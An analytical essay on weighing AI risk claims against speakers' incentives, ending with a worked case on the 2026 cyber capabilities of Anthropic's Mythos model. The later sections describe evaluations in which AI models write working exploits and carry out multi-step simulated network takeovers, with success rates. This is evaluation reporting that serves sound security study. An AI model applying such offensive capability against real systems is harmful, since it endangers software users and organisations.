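AI labs' motives are the hardest to judge. In May 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI told a US Senate committee that an agency should license powerful AI systems. Yet OpenAI also lobbied the European Union not to classify its GPT models as "high risk", according to *Reverse Regulatory Capture*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The two positions are consistent if the company wanted regulation on terms that suited it, which makes a lab's general statement that AI is dangerous difficult to interpret. A specific admission, such as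 that its current model failed a safety test, is easier to interpret because it exposes the lab to lawsuits and worries customers.

Officials have incentives of their own. The economist Bruce Yandle reviewed proposed regulations for the US government in the 1970s. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), he recalls that he had expected to teach regulators some economics, but many already knew it. He came to think they were protecting their own interests by trying to avoid mistakes, keep enforcement costs down and not anger legislators. An agency that monitors AI would probably suffer much more for missing a catastrophe than for issuing an unnecessary warning. Governments that want investment, however, have a motive to play down risks. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), by Birhane, Angius and colleagues, cites German authorities who discussed withdrawing laws to stay attractive to technology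 companies.

Birhane and colleagues also describe how AI companies build ties with academics through sponsored PhDs, joint grants and posts that let a professor take a company salary while publishing under a university's name. They argue that industry funding steers research towards conclusions that favour industry. For a risk claim, the direction of the bias depends on what the company currently wants people to believe. A professor who relies on a company for computing power has a reason to agree with it when it warns of a risk, and also when it offers reassurance because it is fighting a law.

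It is often unclear whether someone at a nonprofit warns of a risk because a safety organisation pays them, or took the job because they already thought the risk was real. The salary explains much less of the warning in the second case. Checking what they said before they had the job helps distinguish the two.

### The charge of regulatory capture

The best-known argument that AI warnings are self-serving is that companies use them to achieve regulatory capture. Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, define this as industry co-opting regulation so that the rules put private welfare ahead of public welfare. A company might do this by frightening politicians into passing rules that it can afford to follow but its smaller rivals can't.

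David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's adviser on AI, made this charge against Anthropic in October 2025. Jack Clark, one of the company's founders, had published an essay calling AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine", according to 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) quotes Sacks as replying that the company was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also blamed Anthropic for a "frenzy" of state regulation that he said was damaging startups. He was still making the charge in August 2026, after leaving the White House, according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026).

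The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reports that Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic was closely aligned with the administration in many areas. This part of his answer doesn't show whether Anthropic exaggerates risk, because a company could agree with the administration about most things and still do so. Sacks has an interest too, because venture capitalists like him make money from startups, and he says the rules he objects to would hurt startups.

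If Sacks is right about the motive, Anthropic would issue its warnings whether or not they were true, so their likelihood ratio would be close to 1. That is a reason to set the company's opinion aside, but not to think the risk is small or to discount evidence that others have checked. People who make the charge often treat the motive as proof that the warnings are false.

The details of a proposed rule are better evidence of motive than anything either side says about the other's character. If a lab asks for licences that cost every developer the same large sum, regulatory capture is a good explanation, because a startup would struggle to pay. Capture is a worse explanation if the rule exempts small firms and puts most of the burden on the lab that asked for it.

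Birhane and colleagues use "capture" mainly for the opposite behaviour, in which companies weaken or evade rules. They identified 27 mechanisms of capture, such as lobbying and jobs for former officials, and found 249 instances in 100 news articles. The most common justifications were all reasons to regulate less, namely that regulation stifles innovation, is red tape, and conflicts with the national interest. The researchers didn't try to measure how much capture occurs, so their counts can't show whether companies play risks down more often than up. But the findings do show that "industry has an interest" is too vague to be an objection to a warning, because much of the industry's lobbying would be easier if nobody were worried.

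### Bootleggers and Baptists

Yandle's article is the standard account of how groups with very different motives come to support the same policy. His example is laws that closed American bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported them on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, liked them because they closed their legal competitors for the day. Regulators were content too, because a simple ban is easy to administer.

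Suppose someone takes the agreement of these three groups as evidence that Sunday drinking is harmful. The bootlegger would support the law whether or not drinking did any harm. So would a Baptist whose objection was purely religious, and an official who mainly wanted a rule that was easy to enforce. Each endorsement has a likelihood ratio of about 1, so together they leave the probability of harm about the same. The groups differ a great deal, but none of their differences would have led any of them to oppose the law if drinking were harmless.

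In the Reason article *AI's Cozy Crony Capitalism*, Yandle applies the theory to Altman's Senate testimony. He casts Altman as the Baptist for appealing to protect humanity, and as the bootlegger because he might help write standards that every competitor would have to meet. Microsoft and Google soon called for regulation too. Yandle allows that Altman's appeal may have been altruistic, adding "who can know?"

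The theory explains support for a policy, which is the last of the five steps in a risk claim, but explains much less about the earlier steps. A company that wants licensing has a motive to say that its models are dangerous, but that motive doesn't affect a test of those models by someone who doesn't care about licensing. The R Street Institute, an American think tank, also points out that such alliances need not be cynical. A Baptist's good evidence about alcohol is still good when a bootlegger supports the same policy, so the listener should discount the bootlegger and assess the Baptist's evidence.

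### Whether different biases cancel out

Philosophers disagree about how often this kind of coalition produces agreement on facts. Aviezer Tucker thinks such a coalition is an unlikely source of that agreement. In *The epistemic significance of consensus* (2003), he compares the possible explanations of an agreement by how probable each makes it. He argues that when a large and varied group agrees freely, shared knowledge tends to make the agreement much more probable than rival explanations do.

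Suppose three groups have different biases, and each bias independently has a 30% chance of leading its group to the view in question. The chance that all three reach that view is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%. If knowledge would lead all three there even half the time, it explains their agreement far better than bias does.

Tucker was responding to the philosopher Miriam Solomon, who had argued that biases do sometimes line up. In *It Isn't The Thought That Counts* (2001), she calls influences such as pride, peer pressure and loyalty to one's own data "decision vectors", a term she chose for its neutrality because these influences can help science as well as harm it.

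One of her examples comes from quantum mechanics. Around 1930 physicists settled on the Copenhagen interpretation, which treats chance as a basic feature of nature. The physicist David Bohm later worked out a satisfactory alternative in which every event has a cause. Drawing on the historian James Cushing, Solomon says that Wolfgang Pauli dismissed it on religious grounds, Albert Einstein because it let distant objects affect each other, and Werner Heisenberg because it clashed with his view that physics can't be separated from the observer. Anti-communist feeling also counted against it, since communists favoured causal theories. Einstein and Heisenberg disagreed deeply about quantum mechanics, so someone who saw both reject Bohm's theory might reasonably have concluded that it was flawed.

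Agreement can be correct even when bias helped produce it. Solomon says that geologists in the 1960s tended to accept continental drift when the evidence came from their own branch of geology, or when colleagues put pressure on them. She still thinks the consensus was good, because by then the theory had successes in every branch.

Miller agrees with Solomon about how easily biases can align, and his main example is the stomach ulcer. For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, doctors agreed that excess acid caused ulcers, but the rival theory that bacteria caused them was right. In 1984 Barry Marshall infected himself with the bacteria and cured himself with antibiotics to support this theory, and in 2005 he and Robin Warren won a Nobel Prize for their work.

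Miller identifies several separate reasons the mistake persisted. Palmer, an eminent scientist, had published an apparent refutation of the bacterial theory in 1954, and the theory's supporters had much lower status. Accepted physiology suggested that bacteria couldn't survive in stomach acid. Drug companies were also selling patented antacids that patients had to keep taking, whereas a course of antibiotics would end the need for them.

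The case shows that Tucker can't assume each bias has only a small chance of producing the shared view. It is a weaker example of conflicting interests producing agreement, because only the drug companies had an interest in the ordinary sense. Palmer's paper was a common source, and the belief about acid was an honest mistake. Other writers explain the episode differently. The philosopher Paul Thagard thinks the bacterial theory didn't explain enough until the 1980s.

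Miller also objects that Tucker's multiplication applies only to unanimity. If each of 100 people has a 95% chance of accepting a view, the chance that all 100 accept it is only 0.6%, but the chance that at least 90 do is about 99%. People usually call 90 out of 100 a consensus, so biases can produce a consensus far more easily than the multiplication implies. Tucker published a rebuttal in 2014.

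How strongly cross-sector agreement supports an AI risk claim depends on which way each sector is biased. Suppose four independent sectors would each endorse a true claim 80% of the time. If each would endorse a false claim only 20% of the time, all four are 256 times (4 × 4 × 4 × 4) as likely to endorse a true claim as a false one. If each has its own reason to issue the warning and would endorse a false claim 70% of the time, the ratio falls to about 1.7. The table of incentives lists a reason to warn for every sector, so a reader can't assume the ratio is 256 just because the sectors are different. Someone has to show that at least some of the people who agree would have preferred to say something else.

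The same scrutiny applies to dissenters. Solomon holds that a consensus is justified only when one theory has all the empirical success. The historian Naomi Oreskes objects in *The devil is in the (historical) details* that arguably no theory has ever met this standard, including the geologists' theory that Solomon uses as her model. She adds that Solomon overlooks how people have used dissent as a political tool, for example against the evidence that tobacco causes cancer. Readers should discount the claims of an AI sceptic who works for a company facing new rules as much as those of a worried official who wants a bigger budget.

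### Miller's three conditions applied to AI panels

Miller argues that knowledge is likely to be the best explanation of a consensus when three conditions are all met, and that each condition is a matter of degree.

The members must share standards, which means they use words in the same sense and accept the same kinds of evidence. Miller's example of failure is the 1994 United Nations population conference in Cairo. According to the sociologist Saul Halfon, delegates could act as if they agreed because the document left terms such as "women's empowerment" and "family planning" open to interpretation.

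AI panels do only moderately well at ensuring that their members mean the same thing. Saeri and colleagues defined catastrophe in numbers for their Delphi study, but the definition also covered harms that they warn may not be equivalent. LEAP's forecasters received precise questions and still misread at least one. Contributors to the International AI Safety Report probably come closest to a shared meaning because they argue over the wording, although some of that wording is as loose as Cairo's.

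Agreement deserves more weight when different methods appear to support the same conclusion and no known contrary evidence has been left out. The evidence that AI agents can break into computers can come from benchmarks, controlled tests and actual incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face, which have different weaknesses. A claim about human extinction has no past cases to draw on, so experts rely much more on argument. A single panel usually rates both kinds of claim, and its agreement on the first deserves more weight.

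To support his condition of social diversity, Miller imagines a consensus that passive smoking doesn't cause lung cancer, in which tobacco companies turn out to have paid for every study. The companies' money would then explain the agreement better than knowledge would, however varied the studies were. Miller concludes that varied evidence can't replace a varied group of people.

He adds that diversity guards against influences nobody has thought of, much as random assignment in a medical trial balances out unknown differences between patients. LEAP's organisers could reweight for ties to effective altruism only because they already suspected that those ties mattered.

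The Delphi study had few officials or frontier company employees, and LEAP has no separate government group. Neither panel has many people whose income depends on AI seeming safe, though their agreement with a risk claim would do most to rule out self-interest as the explanation. A better panel would include chip makers, open-weight developers and investors, and would report each group's answers separately.

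### When opposed interests do help

Economists have studied the same problem with models in which advisers know the truth, have a stake in the decision and can lie without penalty. In *A model of expertise* (2001), Vijay Krishna and John Morgan consider a decision maker who consults two such advisers in turn. Consulting the second adviser never helps if both are biased in the same direction, but always helps if their biases are opposed.

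For example, suppose an official must set the strictness of a safety rule from 0 to 10 and wants it to match the danger, which is 5. A security vendor would like the rule to be 7. If the official asks only that vendor, it has a reason to exaggerate the danger. A second vendor who also wants a strict rule has no reason to correct the exaggeration, but a chip maker who would like the rule to be 3 does.

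The official still can't rely fully on the chip maker, who would also want to argue that an honest 5 is too high. Krishna and Morgan prove that two rounds of advice cannot bring out the whole truth in every case, but that a longer debate can if the advisers are opposed and can answer each other. This is a good reason to have each side reply to the other's objections instead of interviewing them separately.

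Advisers with the same bias can also be useful if neither hears the other first. *Robustness of full revelation in multisender cheap talk* (Meyer, Moreno de Barreda and Nafziger, 2019) describes Krishna and Morgan's observation about this case. Suppose the official puts two vendors who want a stricter rule in separate rooms and promises to use the lower of their two numbers. If the true number is 5 and the first vendor says so, the second gains nothing by saying 7, because the rule will still be 5, and saying 3 would make the rule looser. So each does best by being honest if the other is. The scheme fails if the vendors can agree beforehand to say 7. This is another reason to collect experts' answers privately before any discussion.

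Battaglini (2002), in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, found that the official can do still better when the decision has more than one part. Suppose the official must set both a limit on chip exports and a budget for security software. The chip maker wants a lower export limit than the official does but agrees on the budget, while the vendor wants a bigger budget but agrees on the export limit. The official should therefore ask the chip maker about the budget and the vendor about exports. Neither gains by lying, because each controls only the part of the decision on which they agree with the official. This works however large the conflicts are, as long as the two advisers' biases don't run along the same line.

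Meyer and colleagues show that Battaglini's method fails when the options are limited or the official isn't sure what the advisers want. If the vendor secretly owns shares in a chip company, its advice on exports is no longer disinterested. If one fixed budget has to pay for both measures, an answer about one affects the other. Meyer and colleagues find that honest advice is still possible under some conditions, which depend on the particular biases and limits.

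All these models assume that the advisers know the truth, which nobody does about a future AI catastrophe. Their lessons still apply to narrower questions. A lab is a poor judge of whether the government should license AI, but it may have nothing to gain by lying about how long it takes to repair a software flaw. Someone comparing the sectors can break the claim into steps and, for each step, give most weight to the people who know about it and don't care what the answer is.

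### Statements against interest

A statement against interest, meaning one that harms the speaker's own interests, carries more weight because people seldom harm themselves to say something false. In the example with three speakers, the person who stood to lose had a ratio of 6 because that person would hardly ever endorse the claim if it were untrue.

The oil company Exxon shows how much a sector's interests can matter. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023) collected all 16 known forecasts of global warming that the company's scientists reported between 1977 and 2003, in seven internal memos and five published papers. Depending on the method of comparison, 63% to 83% of them accurately predicted the temperatures that followed. On average, the scientists expected warming of 0.20°C per decade, which matched the forecasts of academic and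 government scientists within the margin of error. They also predicted that human-caused warming would become detectable around 2000, give or take five years. In public, meanwhile, the company stressed uncertainty and disparaged climate models.

Suppose an outsider had seen both Exxon's internal memos and its public statements in 1982. Exxon had a motive to express doubt in public whether or not warming was real, so that doubt had a likelihood ratio of about 1. Its scientists had no such motive to tell their managers that the company's main product would heat the planet, and they could have reported welcome news if their findings had supported it. From this alone, the outsider could have concluded that the memos deserved more trust than the public statements, decades before temperature measurements could confirm it.

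The memos weren't strictly statements against interest, since their writers didn't expect the public to read them. They are credible mainly because nobody wrote them to persuade the public. The scientists also often worked with outside researchers, and some of the forecasts they reported came from third parties, so they weren't a fully independent source. Supran and Oreskes disclose that they have given expert input to some of the lawsuits against the company, so they have an interest too. But the documents are public, so anyone can check the numbers.

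For AI, the nearest equivalents are internal test results, incident reports and staff messages that come out through leaks or lawsuits. A risk warning in a company's share prospectus may look similar but is much weaker evidence. Companies can face lawsuits for leaving a risk out, so their lawyers tend to list every risk they can.

The same reasoning applies to experts quoted in the news. Fear of hackers helps the security companies iVerify and Doppel sell their products. Numa Dhamani of iVerify doubted that AI agents could seize the internet, while Rahul Madduluri of Doppel was more worried. Dhamani's view deserves somewhat more weight if we consider only commercial interest, because it goes against iVerify's. However, it may matter more which of them knows the subject better.

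### When a cost is also advertising

A company that holds back a product as too dangerous gives up sales, which suggests it is speaking against its own interest, but it also advertises that it has built something extremely powerful. Anthropic's restriction of its Mythos model in 2026 could be read either way.

A lab's decision to hold back a model is weaker evidence of danger the more often the lab would hold back an ordinary model. Suppose a lab would hold back a dangerous model 70% of the time and an ordinary one 10% of the time. The decision is then 7 times as likely if the model is dangerous, so the likelihood ratio is 7. If the lab values the publicity enough to hold back an ordinary model 40% of the time, the ratio falls to 1.75.

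The first thing to work out is what the company gave up. A lab short of computing power may have been unable to serve more customers anyway, and one that sells early access to a few large firms may lose little. The effect on rivals also matters. When the head of a leading lab urges the whole industry to slow down, as Amodei did in September 2026, the slowdown would also hold back rivals trying to catch up. The lab would give stronger evidence of sincerity by pausing on its own.

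Holding a product back is also a weak signal because an exaggerator loses less by doing it than an honest company does. A mediocre model would have earned less if released, and customers who can't use it can't find out that it is mediocre. To be convincing, a signal has to make the exaggerator lose more. Letting outside experts test the model and publish whatever they find comes much closer to this, since a company that has told the truth has little to fear from their report.

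## Worked case: the cyber risk claims of 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available because it was so good at breaking into software. By mid-June people in all four sectors had responded, and some of them had tried the model. This makes it an unusually good case for comparing agreement with tests.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) contains several claims that later commentators often treated as one. Anthropic said its model Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It said the model could also write exploits, which are programs that turn a flaw into a working attack. It called both abilities a leap over earlier models and said AI could now outdo "all but the most skilled humans" at this work. It expected similar models to spread soon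 and warned that the fallout "could be severe", without giving a probability. It proposed letting defenders use the model first.

The claim that the model is a leap over earlier ones and the claim that compares it with humans need different evidence. Showing that an older model can do the same job refutes the first claim, but it also means the danger is greater, because more people already have the ability.

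The most striking evidence on exploits came from Anthropic's own staff. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe asking models to exploit flaws in the Firefox browser. Claude Opus 4.6, the company's next-best model, had produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts, and Mythos produced 181. The target was a test version of part of the browser, without the sandbox that would normally contain such an attack. Outsiders could check little of the rest, because more than 99% of the flaws had no patch yet and Anthropic withheld the details.

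### Who had tried the model

Anthropic first shared Mythos with eleven partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and with more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. It called the programme Project Glasswing and offered up to $100 million of free usage. The partners ran Mythos on their own code, so they had their own evidence, but they also had a reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), dated 2 June, reports that the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity and announces about 150 new members.

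Britain's AI Security Institute ran its own trials of the model within weeks, but finance officials mostly relied on what others told them. Reuters' *Fears of unfettered hacking spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI model overstated* (20 May 2026) describes officials in several countries meeting banks to assess the risk, and the White House considering rules for the release of new models. Anthropic also briefed the Financial Stability Board, which brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators, according to the technology site Tech Jack Solutions. An official who raises the alarm after such a briefing is mostly passing on Anthropic's evidence. Bank IT staff had something closer to first-hand knowledge because they were fixing scores of weaknesses in their own systems.

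More government statements followed in June. DSIT and NCSC's *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026), from Britain's technology ministry and its National Cyber Security Centre, credits Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with a "step-change in cyber capabilities". But it cites the AI Security Institute, which belongs to the same ministry, so the two shouldn't count as separate opinions. The Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, also issued a warning that month. Its members routinely share intelligence, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than five independent assessments would be. The US government got some evidence of its own when Mythos found flaws in classified systems. But outsiders can't inspect those flaws, and iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US gov systems* (2026) reports that it was unclear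 whether anyone could have exploited them immediately.

The security practitioners who spoke to Reuters in May thought the public response was overblown. Isaac Evans, who runs the security firm Semgrep, called Mythos "a real technical advance" but said its known effects in the field didn't justify the reaction. A vulnerability researcher with early access said AI had been finding more bugs than anyone could handle "for months if not years", and that the hard part was checking and fixing them without breaking anything. Cynthia Kaiser, a former FBI cyber official now at the security company Halcyon, pointed out that most threats still don't use AI.

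The practitioners and the officials largely agreed on capability, so this was not simply a dispute between industry and government. Evans and the researcher both accepted that the model was an improvement. They disagreed with policymakers about the later steps of the claim: how soon attackers would benefit, how much harm would follow and what response that justified.

### The AI Security Institute's evaluation

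The AI Security Institute started with capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a system and retrieve hidden text. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos solves expert-level exercises 73% of the time. No model could complete one before April 2025.

These exercises test one skill at a time, whereas a real attack involves a sequence of many steps. So the institute also used a simulated company network in which a full takeover requires 32 steps and would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best. It failed to finish a second simulation, built around industrial equipment.

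Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of a model's success rate. If a model finishes 3 of 10, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The AI Security Institute later tested a newer version of Mythos, which completed the first network in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial one in 3 of 10. The newer version was probably better, but luck could account for part of the change.

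The more important limit is that the targets were easy. The networks had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. It also started with access to the network, which a real attacker has to obtain first. The institute concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended systems by itself, but said it couldn't be sure whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. The test could also have understated the model's ability, because results were still improving when each run hit its spending limit.

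### How big the leap in exploits was

AI hacking was already improving quickly when Mythos arrived. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, the institute estimated in November 2025 that the length of cyber tasks that models could reliably complete was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. Over a year, the first rate multiplies task length by about 2.8 and the second by about 5.9. A new model could therefore be much better than the last one without exceeding the trend.

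The research group Epoch AI tried to measure the difference in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (11 June 2026) by combining about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which test exploits, into one index. Mythos was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. That range excludes zero, so the leap was probably real, but its size is uncertain. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

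Epoch AI is independent, but many of the numbers in its index came from Anthropic. It names four tests that account for much of the jump, and Anthropic ran Mythos on three of them:

| Test | Who ran Mythos | Mythos Preview | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: full control of a browser component | Anthropic, with checks by the benchmark's authors | 21 of 41 flaws | 0 of 41 for every other model in the standard setup |
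| ExploitGym: working exploits for known flaws | Anthropic | 157 of 898 | 15 of 898 for Opus 4.6 |
| SCONE-bench: simulated theft from blockchain contracts | Anthropic | $35 million | About $20 million for the next-best model |
| The institute's company network | AI Security Institute | 22 of 32 steps | 16 of 32 for Opus 4.6 |

The first three rows come from Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, another post by Anthropic staff. Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley of Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd built ExploitBench, which scores exploits automatically, and verified Anthropic's results from its transcripts. That check could have exposed an exaggeration. Lee also wrote that he and another researcher had once discussed a way to exploit one of the flaws and dismissed it as too complex, and that Mythos then carried it out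 flawlessly.

Mythos beat Opus 4.6 by a factor of about 90 on Firefox, 10 on ExploitGym and 1.4 on the institute's network. These results can all be right, because some tests count only complete successes and others give credit for partial progress. Suppose an exploit takes ten steps and a model gets each one right 60% of the time. It will complete all ten in

**0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.6%**

of attempts. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will succeed in 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. The second model is only one and a half times as reliable at each step, but it produces nearly 60 times as many exploits. Anyone can make the same improvement sound modest or enormous by choosing which ratio to quote. For an attacker the number of complete successes matters most, so Anthropic's choice was defensible.

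Some of the dispute arose because two versions of Mythos Preview shared a name. Epoch AI found that several early comparisons with GPT-5.5 used the earlier version, which was about as good as GPT-5.5. The version that went to the Glasswing partners was much stronger. Some of the benchmarks were also so close to their maximum scores that they could hardly show a difference. The sceptics who said Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were level had read the published results correctly, but they were describing the earlier version.

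The claim of a leap in exploits therefore holds up well. The institute's tests and the academics' checks support it, and nobody has published a test in which an older model matched the stronger version.

Evidence of uplift is much thinner. Carlini and colleagues report that engineers at Anthropic with no formal security training asked Mythos for an exploit in the evening and had a working one the next morning. The researcher who spoke to Reuters said Mythos could find more flaws than earlier models, and with simpler instructions. Both accounts suggest that less skilled people could do more harm with the model, but neither compares people who had it with similar people who didn't.

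### Why the gain in finding flaws is unclear

The evidence that Mythos is better at finding flaws initially looks just as strong. Epoch AI found that 21 notable organisations recorded 142% more high- and critical-severity flaws in April than the 2025 average, and 262% more in May. Wiblin cites a rise in Firefox security fixes from 25 in January to 423 in April.

But spending rose as well, since Anthropic was giving away up to $100 million of usage to people looking for flaws. The number found depends on both:

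**flaws found = money spent on searching × flaws found per dollar**

A rise of 262% means 3.6 times as many flaws. If spending tripled over the same period, the number of flaws found per dollar rose by only about 20%, and if spending went up fivefold, that number fell. Epoch AI concluded that nobody could tell from the public evidence how much better Mythos was on a fixed budget.

Wiblin's breakdown of the Firefox figures helps a little. Fixes rose from about 25 a month in 2025 to about 65 in February and March, when Mozilla was already working with Opus 4.6 and a new system for running it. They rose much further once Mozilla added Mythos. He infers that the system and the model both made a large difference, although the effort may have grown too.

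Carlini and colleagues came closest to an equal-budget comparison when they ran each model once on each of about 7,000 starting points in open-source software. In the two mildest categories of crash, Opus 4.6 caused roughly 250 to 275 and Mythos caused 595, a little over twice as many. Mythos also took complete control of ten programs, while Opus took complete control of none. One run each may not mean equal spending, though, because a run of Mythos may cost more.

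The best-known result on the other side is from curl, a data transfer program whose code is among the most heavily checked in the world. Mythos found one low-severity flaw there and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found problems better than earlier tools had. His opinion is useful because he gained nothing from Project Glasswing's success. However, several other AI tools had already searched the same code, so Mythos may have found little because it is no better than those tools or because they had left little to find. The result rules out an ability to find serious flaws everywhere, but it is weaker evidence about ordinary, less thoroughly checked software.

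Epoch AI thinks Mythos's advantage in this area is mostly that it raises fewer false alarms and is better at judging which flaws are serious. This may matter a lot, because people have to check its findings. Partners have made similar comments. Anthony Grieco of Cisco, for example, told Reuters that the model helps experienced staff lower the rate of false positives.

### The AISLE replication

Soon after the announcement, a startup called AISLE reported that much cheaper models could identify some of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Its researchers gave eight models the relevant code for two of the published flaws. All eight recognised a fairly simple flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, but only one fully identified a subtler flaw in another system, OpenBSD, even though the question hinted at what to look for.

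Prominent critics, including the security expert Bruce Schneier and the AI researcher Gary Marcus, cited the study, and people went on to use it as proof that small models could do what Mythos had done. The study didn't show this, because AISLE had already chosen the right piece of code, while Mythos had to find it. AISLE also asked the models only to reason about an exploit, and accepted that building one might take a model like Mythos.

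The choice of code to show a model matters because of false alarms. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, ten of which contain a serious flaw, and a model flags 90% of the flawed functions and 5% of the sound ones. The model will look excellent when shown a single flawed function. But when run on the whole program, it will flag 9 real flaws and about 500 sound functions, so fewer than one in fifty of its warnings will be right. AISLE's first experiment measured how often models catch real flaws, but whether a cheap model can replace an expensive one depends mostly on how often it flags sound code.

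In a test closer to the original task, Semgrep gave several models, including Opus 4.6, the files containing the two flaws and asked them to find vulnerabilities. None identified either flaw. Semgrep sells code-scanning tools, and its chief executive told Reuters that the response to Mythos went too far, so the company had no obvious reason to make Mythos look special. AISLE then built software that automatically narrowed the search, and cheap models using it rediscovered the FreeBSD flaw. AISLE did not report that they rediscovered the OpenBSD flaw.

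Together, these experiments show that a good search system can make up for some of the difference between models in finding simple flaws, but they barely affect the claim about exploits. AISLE also has a commercial interest in showing that cheap models with good software around them can match Mythos, because it sells an AI product that finds and fixes flaws.

Wiblin noticed that if existing models can already find such flaws, Anthropic exaggerated how special its model was but understated how widespread the danger is. Both sides tended to miss that evidence against the company's boast can also support its warning.

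### What the insiders' behaviour adds

Wiblin put the odds that Mythos's abilities had been overstated at 50/50. One of his reasons for taking Anthropic seriously was that well-informed insiders were acting as though their systems were vulnerable, though he acknowledged that nondisclosure agreements or a wish to please Anthropic might explain their behavior.

A nondisclosure agreement can explain why sceptical insiders didn't speak up, but not why others praised the model. Wanting to please Anthropic can explain the praise, but it doesn't explain why a bank's own staff would spend weeks on repairs. A third possible explanation is caution. A bank that hears its software may have many security holes will probably look for them even if it doubts the claim, because looking takes little effort compared with the harm a missed hole could do.

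Suppose an organisation would react this way with a probability of 95% if Anthropic's claims were accurate and 70% if they were exaggerated. Its reaction has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.4, and four such reactions have a combined ratio of about 3.4, even if the organisations decided independently. Anthropic said it would charge Glasswing participants once the free credits ran out, and a decision to pay is more informative. If 60% of users would pay full price for a good product and 15% would pay it for one whose abilities were exaggerated, each renewal has a likelihood ratio of 4.

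Wiblin retracted his line that Mythos could break into almost any computer. Insiders' behaviour can't establish that claim, because people who search for flaws may believe the flaws are there without believing that Mythos could get all the way in. The institute's tests, which used undefended networks, also left that point open. Wiblin could have kept the line and defended the general mood of his video, so his correction is also a reason to trust the claims he didn't withdraw.

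### How hashes let a claim be checked later

Wiblin also pointed to evidence that doesn't depend on how anyone behaves. Anthropic couldn't describe unpatched flaws without helping attackers, so it published hashes of its reports instead. A hash is a short string of characters that a standard formula computes from a file, and it works a little like a sealed envelope:

1. Anthropic writes a report on a flaw, runs it through the formula and publishes the resulting hash.
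2. Nobody can work backwards from the hash to the report, so attackers learn nothing.
3. After the software's maintainers have fixed the flaw, Anthropic publishes the report.
4. Anyone can run the report through the same formula. If even one character has changed, the hash won't match.

The April post ends with 15 hashes of reports on flaws or exploits in browsers, operating systems, a phone's lock screen and other software. Carlini and colleagues promised to reveal each report within 135 days of telling the maintainers about the flaw, which meant by 20 August for anything they had reported by the day of the announcement. A match between a revealed report and its hash proves that Anthropic had exactly that report when it published the hash.

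Published hashes are better evidence than a press release because they are easy for an honest company to produce, while a company that is bluffing sets a date on which everyone will find out. Anthropic notes, however, that the hidden file could be empty. Even if it contains a real flaw, the hash doesn't show whether the model found the flaw alone, how much the search cost, or whether another model could have done the same. A company could also publish a thousand hashes and later open only the fifty best reports, so it is important to count the ones that stay closed.

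Anthropic has since turned the idea into a public ledger. The ledger has 7,349 entries on the dashboard updated on 2 November (Anthropic, 2026), and any that Anthropic withdraws stay visible and are marked as withdrawn. The date on each entry comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the hash first appeared, so a careful checker should rely only on the date when someone outside the company saved a copy.

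The same dashboard is the best available check on the claim of "thousands" of flaws. By 2 November, Anthropic's models had produced 37,966 candidates. Outside security firms engaged by Anthropic had reviewed 6,376 and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2%, so thousands of the flaws are real. But the total covers every level of severity and several Claude models, and the confirmed flaws include some that others had already reported and some that maintainers don't intend to fix. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to maintainers, 3,225 without an outside review, and knew of patches for 629. About one in eight reported flaws therefore had a known fix, which supports a researcher's statement to Reuters in May that finding flaws was no longer the hard part.

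### The August letter

In August more than 100 organisations signed OpenAI's open letter *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, which warned that AI-enabled attacks would become "far more widespread and sophisticated" in the coming months. The signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* describes the others as cloud providers, security companies, AI companies, telecoms, financial firms and think tanks.

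Most of these signatories sell something the letter recommends. It urges every organisation to treat cyber defence almost like an emergency and to use AI for it, and it asks security companies to provide tools and practical help and governments to pay for more defence. An AI lab, a cloud provider or a security vendor would gain from all this whether or not attacks were about to get much worse, so their signatures have a likelihood ratio not far above 1. Banks and telecoms are mainly buyers and would have to pay for the better security. That makes their agreement more informative, but according to Axios the letter contained no commitments, deadlines or specific investments from anyone, so signing it required little of them.

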